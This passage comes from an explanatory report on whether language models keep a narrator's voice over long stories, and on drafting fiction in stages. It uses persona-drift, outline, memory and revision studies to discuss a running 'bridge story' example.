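> She sat in the car for a long moment and let the weight of it settle over her. Wendell had been afraid, she realised. Fear made people do things they would never have believed of themselves.

The voice can change gradually without any obvious mistake, so an editor who compared section 11 only with section 10 might not notice.

### Returning to the default or wandering

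The second passage sounds like a model's default voice, but that doesn't prove the voice was drifting toward it. A voice also varies by chance, and some scenes need more explanation than others. To separate these causes, a researcher can have the same model write the story again without the samples, as a matched default, and compare the two versions section by section.

Suppose a reader counts the sentences in each section that explain a character's feelings or motives:

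| | Section 1 | Section 6 | Section 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched default | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| Story A | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Story B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Story C | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Story A starts seven sentences away from the default version and ends one away, so it is returning to the default. Story B also explains more as it goes on, but so does the default version, probably because endings need more explanation. The two stay seven sentences apart, so Story B has kept its voice on this measure. Story C is inconsistent, explaining nothing at first and then more than the default version does. The pattern in Story A could be chance because it is only one story, so an experiment needs many pairs of a story and its default version.

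### Sarcastic and cold assistants over 100 turns

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) applied this method to chatbots. The study used 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every script once in their default manner, once as a sarcastic adviser and once as a cold, machine-like one, for a total of 90,000 replies. The instructions for each persona described its manner and included three sample dialogues, so they were a little like a style guide with sample texts.

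An LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 7 on five measures. Three of them (harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication) track sarcasm, and the other two (empathic language and human-likeness) track coldness. The distance from the default is:

$$D_{i,c,k}=\left|Y_{i,c,k}-Y_{i,0,k}\right|$$

Here $Y_{i,c,k}$ is the score on measure $k$ for reply $i$ under persona $c$, and $Y_{i,0,k}$ is the score for the same model's default reply to the same message. The table shows the average distance on the measures that matter for each persona.

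| Model | Persona | Early turns | Late turns | Share of distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

All six distances from the default shrank, though the one for Gemini's sarcasm shrank only slightly. Random change is a poor explanation for the two largest drops, because scores scattered evenly across the scale would be at least 1.5 from the default on average, wherever the default was.

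The topic also made a difference. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic persona's distance fell by 0.67 in conversations about entertainment and by 1.55 in the other three domains. For the cold persona, the drops were 0.29 and 0.62. If the same pattern holds in fiction, the bridge story's narrator is most likely to lose the dry tone in serious scenes, such as the hearing.

One weakness of this study is its judge, DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote the user messages and was one of the models under test. Its scores for human-likeness agreed only moderately with people's. Reani and colleagues also used a sliding window for long conversations. This normally means dropping the oldest messages, so by the end the models may no longer have had their early replies to imitate.

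*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds. Their scores for style, knowledge and staying in character all fell, and their answers to a personality test moved towards the answers each model gave with no character to play. Every conversation fitted inside the model's context window, so lack of space can't explain these changes.

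The decline was larger when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. Writing the bridge story is probably closer to the first situation, because the model has to follow an outline and 40 rules while keeping up the voice.

Both studies are about conversation, so their findings may not apply to continuous prose. In a chat, half of the messages come from a user who writes in an ordinary way and expects a useful answer. Each of these messages may pull the model back to its default voice, and a model that writes a story in one go doesn't receive them.

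### When a long session changes the default

The surrounding text can also override a model's default voice. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an assistant's normal manner during long programming sessions. They copied a real session at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after hours of debugging.

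A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. To rule out length as the cause of lower scores, the researchers also asked each question after meaningless filler of the same length. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no loss.

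Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already shifted after one step of the session, rather than drifting gradually. Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.17 according to the main judge but −0.12 according to a GPT judge. The ranking of models varied less between judges, and it doesn't simply follow the models' age. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

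Response length, which can be measured without a judge, also changed. When told to output a single command and nothing else, four Claude models typically wrote 1.5 to 10 times as much text after a real session as after filler.

Restating the instruction almost completely restored the assistant's manner. The table gives average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten of the sessions.

| Text added to the session | Score out of 3 |
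|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| A short exchange about something unrelated | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| One reminder with a short example | 2.91 |
| The instruction before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which practically gave it the answer the judge was checking for, so the near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Even the unrelated exchanges helped, so part of the effect came from the interruption itself.

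Ding and colleagues also tried restating the session's original goal, but the benefit faded as the session continued. In a long story, a reminder of how the narrator sounds may therefore preserve the voice better than a reminder of the plot. This is again an inference, since most of the sessions were software work and none of the questions asked for fiction.

Together, the chatbot and coding studies suggest that the habits a model acquired in training and the text already in its context window both affect its voice. If the first few sections of a long story sound right, those thousands of words could help the model keep the correct voice. But if section 2 starts to explain the jokes, later sections may do the same.

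### The default persona inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions as itself and in up to 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and recorded its activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). The axis is the difference between two averages:

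$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}-\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average when it fully plays a role. Projecting the activations from a new reply onto $v$ shows how close the model is to its default persona. In Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant end of $v$, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" towards the other end.

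The results for writing are mixed. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models drifted only slightly while helping with writing and stayed within the assistant's range, whereas they drifted much further in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. But when Lu and colleagues grouped individual user messages by their effect, some writing requests did push a model away from the assistant. Requests for a specific authorial voice were among these, while requests for editing kept the model there.

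These findings are compatible if most writing help is editing. They also suggest a model's position can change quickly. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A client who asks for a dry narrator and then sends a note about tightening a paragraph might therefore move the model back towards its default without meaning to.

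Moving a model away from its assistant persona doesn't steer it toward any particular voice. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma hard away from that persona, both began to write mystical, theatrical prose, which would suit the bridge story even less than their default voice.

The axis also doesn't capture much of what people hear as a model's manner. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis after a long coding session, its answers didn't sound any more like the usual assistant. A client therefore couldn't rely on this axis to tell whether section 11 still sounds like section 1.

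### What the default does to a story

The results of *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on fiction, seem at first to contradict the chatbot studies. The researchers stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six models play the main characters from that point. They interviewed the characters at five checkpoints about their knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median drift was zero for every model.

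The stories still became flatter and cooler than what the human authors had written, and they left their central tensions open. Only seven of 240 ended with a character achieving a goal. Most often the characters kept their goals, avoided any irreversible step and waited.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues went back to 3,846 decisions and removed the character's persona while keeping everything else the same. In about three-quarters of cases, the persona already allowed the model's default choice. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. When the default choice and the persona's choice differed, the default was usually more cautious.

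So a character can pass every interview and still act as the model would. In the bridge story, Pruitt doesn't mention the paint on the phone and says nothing at the hearing. A cautious model might well make those choices without an outline, so they would be weak evidence that it had understood her. A scene where she had to threaten Wendell would be a better test. The interviews also measured who a character is, not how a narrator sounds, so their zero drift doesn't show that a prose voice would last.

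The first-chapter comparison by Zierstek and colleagues shows how the default affects narration. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely left the mystery open, though this was only one of seven tests. The researchers' own model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven but lost to Opus 4.8 on three: keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the viewpoint.

A text passes the viewpoint test if a reader can attribute every thought and perception to the narrator or a particular character. This is close to rule 31, so Opus's default habits may help it follow that rule, even though they make it harder to write a narrator who leaves things unexplained. Most of the requests didn't specify how much to reveal, so the low scores for open mysteries show default habits rather than a failure to follow instructions.

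The characters in *ANIMASK* leave conflicts unresolved, while the first chapters settle their mysteries too soon. Both can be true because the first result is about what characters do and the second is about what the reader learns. A default version of the bridge story could explain the forgery fully in section 3 and still have no character act on it in section 12.

### Style by position in long fiction

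The most direct test would be to measure prose style at successive points in long stories and see whether section 11 differs more from the sample texts than section 1 does. No one appears to have published such a measurement for fiction by language models.

The closest substitute is the consistency test by Li and colleagues, which counts shifts in tone, style and perspective as errors. These shifts were extremely rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.004 per 10,000 words, or about seven in nearly 18 million. Perspective errors, the only style errors whose position was published, occurred on average about 12% of the way into a story, which would be in section 2 of the bridge story.

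The judge was looking for contradictions, and voice can change gradually without creating any, so this doesn't establish that voice is stable or that the few slips come early. The two passages about Pruitt at the start of this section, for example, are both in the third person and the past tense, and their facts don't conflict.

Overall quality scores also don't show whether a story keeps its voice, because the voice can change without lowering the score. Wan and Chen found no noticeable decline in writing quality between 10,000 and 100,000 words with their own drafting system, but the voice may still have changed.

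Researchers already have the tools to test properly whether a model keeps its voice through a long text. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how training narrows the range of model fiction, represents the style of each story as a list of 768 numbers. On the main dimension of style, human stories from *The New Yorker* differed by more than two standard deviations from two other collections of human stories. The study uses one list per story, so it can't detect a change partway through, but a researcher could calculate a separate list for each section.

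Any such test would also have to allow for the normal variation in a human author's style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) does this by dividing the difference between a model's text and a human's by the typical difference between two consecutive passages of human writing. A section of the bridge story would then count as having drifted only if it differed from the samples more than a human author's passages normally differ from each other. The same comparison would catch the opposite fault, a narrator who sounds exactly the same in the sleet, on the phone and at the hearing.

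## Giving the brief and drafting the text in stages

A client can work in stages by revealing the brief a piece at a time, adding a rule or a plot point after each draft, or by giving the model the whole brief at the start and asking for the story one section at a time. Both produce a long exchange, but only the second lets the model prepare for all the later plot points from the first section. For example, if the brief says that the signature on a painting will turn out to be forged, the model can describe the paint in an earlier scene so that readers will remember it. If the client adds the forgery six messages later, the model has to go back and make room for it.

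### Revealing the brief a piece at a time

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) measured how adding requirements late affects models' stories in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. They gave six small open models 160 short-story briefs in six genres. Each model received each brief once in a single message and once split over five to nine messages, replying to each message before seeing the next. This produced 960 matched pairs of stories. One brief is about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. The story has to end with her opening a hidden room full of sleeping children, and when the brief is split, that requirement arrives in the sixth and last message.

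LLM judges scored only the final story, using the complete brief. Average adherence fell from 0.852 with the whole brief to 0.742 with the brief in pieces. Structure and coherence, rated from 1 to 5, fell from 3.231 to 2.755, the largest drop among five quality ratings.

Singh and colleagues combine the two measures into a score named Creative Integrity (CI), where $A$ is adherence and $S$ is the structure rating:

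$$\text{CI}=A\times\frac{S-1}{4}$$

Suppose a version of the bridge story meets nine of ten requirements and gets a 3 for structure. Its score is $0.9\times(3-1)/4=0.45$. With a 5 for structure, it would score 0.9. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a story that meets every requirement but is poorly structured can score as low as a well-structured one that meets only half of them.

When the brief came in pieces, the models' average Creative Integrity score fell from 0.488 to 0.347, about 71% of its original value. Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its score, while Granite 4 H Tiny kept 45%. Size doesn't explain the differences well, since the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, kept 75%.

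### Stories that satisfy the same requirements

The drop in adherence could explain the drop in structure, because a story that leaves out a required event may also make less sense. To test this, Singh and colleagues looked at the 180 pairs in which both stories had the same adherence score. Stories written from the whole brief still scored 0.24 points higher on structure, half the gap across all pairs.

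A checklist can't detect this difference. Suppose a client first mentions the green paint in their last message. The model could add a sentence about it to section 3 and another to section 9, and the story would pass every question about the paint. But if nothing else in section 3 changes, Pruitt notices a strange colour on a county bridge and then acts as if she hadn't. Singh and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that models patch an existing story this way when they should replan it.

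The equal pairs are also not a random sample, and two stories can get the same score while missing different requirements. The stories from the piecemeal briefs were worse in some ways, but in these 180 pairs the judges rated them higher for originality and characterisation.

Three volunteers rated 50 of the pairs without knowing which story came from which version. On average, they rated the stories from whole briefs higher by 0.53 points for structure, 0.46 for craft and 0.35 for how well the story suited its genre. They often disagreed about individual stories, giving the same structure rating only about a third of the time. Still, their average rating was higher for the whole-brief story in 35 pairs and for the piecemeal one in 10, with five ties, a split that would be unlikely by chance.

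The study used compressed models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, none of them frontier models. Adherence may drop less in newer models, since Xu and colleagues found that stronger models followed rules from early and late messages equally often. That result doesn't cover structure, though, and even a very capable model can't plant a clue for an ending it hasn't seen yet.

A client who changes the brief halfway through could add the new requirement to the original document and send the full brief in a new chat. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, but it would give the model the same conditions as the version that scored better.

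### Drafting one section at a time

When drafting in stages, the model first writes a plan. The outline of the bridge story already fixes what happens in each section, so the model only has to add details, such as who attends the hearing and how the report ends up face down on the table. The client can read and correct this plan before the model writes any prose.

To draft section 9, the model then gets the whole brief, the plan and a record of the story so far, with a request for that section alone. The record might include these entries:

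> Pruitt is at the county offices and has seen the green paint at Harlan Creek, but doesn't know who put it there.
>
> Details added so far: She told Wendell she would bring potatoes on Sunday.
>
> Unresolved: Who painted over the crack?

A script then counts the section's words and searches for banned ones. An LLM judge answers questions about the five events in the outline entry and looks for conflicts with the record. If the section fails any check, the model revises it using the list of faults. Once the section passes, the model updates the record and moves on to section 10.

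This procedure prevents the most obvious failure of single-pass drafting, which is skipping a section, because each request covers only one section. The client can also use each request to restate how the narrator should sound. But the record may leave out a detail that matters later, and the check is only as reliable as the judge.

### Detailed outlines in 2022

*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of this procedure to write stories of about 3,500 words. Its predecessor, Re3, worked from a three-point outline and often departed from it. DOC split each point into smaller events and then split those again. During drafting, a second, much smaller model made words that fitted the current event more likely to be chosen.

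Human raters compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from the two systems. They judged 65% of DOC's passages faithful to the outline and 68% coherent, compared with 37% and 45% of Re3's. Removing either addition lowered the share of faithful passages. It fell from 65% to 41% without the detailed outline and, in a separate comparison, from 74% to 52% with the second model turned off.

DOC was much less reliable with small events. Only 58.5% of the most detailed outline entries happened in or next to the right passage, and only 37.8% did without the second model. These figures are weak evidence about current models, because DOC drafted with a 2022 model that could process only 1,024 tokens at a time.

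Yang and colleagues also observed that when they put upcoming events in Re3's prompt, the model sometimes wrote those events too early. The secret in the bridge story could be revealed too early in the same way. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened, and a newer model may handle it better.

In another experiment, people spent up to 15 minutes editing the plan before each system wrote the story. They said DOC's passage was closer to their intent in 80% of comparisons, and Re3's in 17%.

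### Keeping a record of the story

Wan and Chen tested how much the form of the record matters. Their system, NSTAgent, gives the model the full outline but no earlier chapters. NSTAgent keeps a record of each character's current state, past events that the outline doesn't mention, and things the story still has to resolve. The model can search or reread earlier chapters and correct factual errors in them. A program rejects any chapter more than 20% over or under its target length, which keeps the total length close to the target.

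The researchers compared this with a running summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter, and with asking for the whole story in one request. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 9.3 | not tested | 8.0 | not tested |
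| Running summary | 9.2 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Structured record | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

At 10,000 words, close to the length of the bridge story, drafting by chapter with a summary barely changed DeepSeek's consistency. It helped GPT-5.6 Luna somewhat, but the structured record added nothing more. At 100,000 words, the record was clearly better for both models. For a story of 12,000 words, the main benefit of drafting in stages may therefore be control over length. Only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts at the whole story came within 20% of the target length, compared with 74% of Luna's.

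Wan and Chen also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek and 20,000-word stories. The full system produced 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the record, the rate rose to 9.4, even though the model reread earlier chapters far more often. Without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting, it rose to 9.8. The running-summary method had a rate of 10.9. Access to the exact wording of earlier chapters therefore mattered at least as much as the record.

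The structured record cost about the same as the summary. With DeepSeek, a 10,000-word story cost about 2 cents in one request, 19 cents with a summary and 17 cents with the record. A 100,000-word story cost $1.39 with a summary and $1.32 with the record. DOME, a more elaborate system, made about 3,500 model calls and cost 76 cents for each 10,000-word story, and it produced more contradictions than a single request.

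### Separating what happened from what characters know

A record that lists only facts would include Wendell's forgery from the start, which could lead the model to write Pruitt as if she already knew.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a memory system that stores facts about the world separately from each character's beliefs. In its example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it while he is away. An ordinary memory holds only the key's new location, so the model has Leo walk straight to it. NarraWorld also stores Leo's mistaken belief, so he checks the drawer first. Two other parts of the memory track unfinished plot developments and possible continuations.

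In tests with GPT-5 as the writer, NarraWorld had 0.185 consistency errors per 10,000 words on 200 stories from ConStory-Bench. Showing GPT-5 the complete text so far resulted in 0.200 errors per 10,000 words, and human readers also found the two methods practically equal. Giving it an outline, a rolling summary and the previous passage resulted in 1.350. As with other counts of contradictions, these rates are useful only for comparisons within the study.

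The result for the complete text matters most for a short piece. The bridge story is short enough for a client to include every finished section in each request, so it doesn't need a memory system.

NarraWorld had a clearer advantage in stories of at least 40,000 words. It scored 90.2 out of 100 for overall quality, compared with 85.0 when the model was given the complete text and 69.6 when it was given the outline and summary. Human readers also rated NarraWorld higher than the complete text, by 84.5 to 80.1. Removing the characters' beliefs lowered the judge's score to 86.0. Removing the links that group events into scenes and plotlines lowered it to 81.1, which is below the score for the complete text. These scores come from only five story openings, with three runs each. The paper doesn't report what the system costs to run, but it lists the cost of building and searching the memory as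 an unsolved problem.

### Seven ways of writing a long text

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared four methods that start with an outline and three that don't, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On one set of quality ratings, SuperWriter, which sets a word count for every paragraph of its outline, came first with 6.50 out of 10. A single plain request came second with 6.07, ahead of the other three outline methods. On another set of ratings, the plain request came first, with 6.70 to SuperWriter's 6.61.

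These differences are too small to mean much, because each average covers nine texts and the scores within each method varied by more than the gaps between methods. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged its own writing. The methods extracted outlines from existing texts, which is a different task from following a client's outline, and Song ran several of the methods with important parts missing or turned off. The paper also ranks CogWriter's outlines second overall in its main results but last at every length in a more detailed appendix table.

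Song concludes more broadly that a good outline doesn't guarantee good writing. The rankings for outlines and finished texts were only moderately correlated, at about 0.45 to 0.58. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with the drop in plan-following that Zierstek and colleagues found between plans and chapters, but this experiment adds little support for it.

### Does revision help?

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of 14 models choose when to outline, draft, review or revise, for up to 50 steps. Each model scored its own sections from 1 to 10, and any section scoring below 8 needed revision.

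More revision didn't reliably lead to better text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised about once per section, while Gemini 3 Pro revised only about one section in 40 but gained more when it did. Kimi K2 Thinking revised more than half of its sections and gained nothing. But five models had a gain of exactly zero, which looks more like a problem with the records than a real result.

Another comparison in the same data, which the paper doesn't make, is less favorable to drafting in stages. The models also did this writing task in a single pass, and if both sets of scores use the same scale, as they appear to, 13 of the 14 models scored lower when drafting in stages. GPT-5.2 fell from 7.37 to 6.64 and Gemini 3 Pro from 7.51 to 7.05. Some models ran out of steps before finishing, but Gemini finished 95% of its texts and still scored lower. A more likely cause is that each model saw only the previous section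 when drafting the next. The human texts behind the tasks also averaged under 2,000 tokens, so there was little need to divide the work.

Feng and colleagues then let Gemini 3 Pro take over part of the job from two Qwen models. When Gemini decided what to do next, both models finished more than 95% of their texts. When it only did the revising, more texts were finished, but the quality didn't reliably improve, and Qwen3-32B's revisions made its sections slightly worse on average. They conclude that planning and criticism matter more than the ability to write. That is too strong, because a model can finish a text within 50 steps without writing it well. The experiment does suggest using the best available model to check the draft as well as polish it.

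### What readers said about 41 AI-written books

*AutoFiction* is a research platform that hosts 41 AI-written books in various genres and collects comments from readers. Early readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but the books often lacked coherence over long stretches. Readers also complained about repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue. The summary of these results gives no ratings or numbers of readers, so we can't tell from it how common each complaint was.

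The University of Maryland's *Autofiction* code repository describes how the books were produced in stages: an outline, chapter drafts, reviews of each chapter and of the whole book, a search for repetition across chapters, and then revision. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the writing, and nobody edited the text by hand. According to Autofiction's *Artifacts* archive, the planning files for the books include a style guide and a continuity sheet.

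The current version of the process drafts chapters in parallel, so a chapter can't draw on the finished text of the one before. That may be one cause of the repetition. Many of the books also came from earlier versions that lacked some of the stages, so the complaints may not apply to the full process. A typical 18-chapter novel with two rounds of revision takes about 200 jobs and costs $120 to $250 at standard prices. That is around 100 times what Wan and Chen paid for 100,000 words, although they used a much cheaper model and didn't revise the book as a whole.

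### When the plan is wrong

*Planning Beyond Text* (2026) argues that when a draft follows a fixed outline, early inconsistencies can spread into later sections, and the story is difficult to revise without rewriting much of what came before. Yang and colleagues saw the first problem in DOC, where an occasional mistake in the detailed outline caused a series of mistakes in the draft.

In a creative brief, though, the outline is one of the requirements. A model that moved the forgery to section 6 because the plot worked better that way would be disobeying the client. The objection applies mainly to whatever the model adds. Suppose it mentions in section 5 that Pruitt broke her wrist last March and was on leave all spring. Everyone at the hearing would then know she couldn't have signed the report, and the outlined scene would make no sense. The model should remove the broken wrist and keep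 the hearing as outlined.

A mistake in section 5 is easiest to fix before the model writes section 6. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system that checks and repairs each scene before adding it to the story's memory. The system reduced contradictions in all three model families tested. Wan and Chen's system can also go back and correct section 5 later.

The results suggest that early errors don't have to multiply. With the structured record, the last 10,000 words of a 100,000-word story had no more contradictions than the last 10,000 words of a 20,000-word one, even though the outline never changed. But a story can be free of contradictions even if its plan is dull or implausible.

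A writer can also let the plan change during drafting. *STORYTELLER* (2025) stores the plot as short statements of who does what to whom and updates them as the story develops. This suits a writer who has only a premise, but it could move events that the client has already placed in the bridge story's brief.

A client who finds a real fault in the outline can change it between sections, but the results from Singh and colleagues suggest doing so early and giving the model the whole revised outline. It may also help to have the model draft the entire story before revising any of it, so that it can adjust the paint in section 3 after writing the hearing. In the test by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted everything first, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished each section before starting the next. Feng and colleagues reported similar quality from both approaches,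 with fewer wasted steps when the model drafted everything first.
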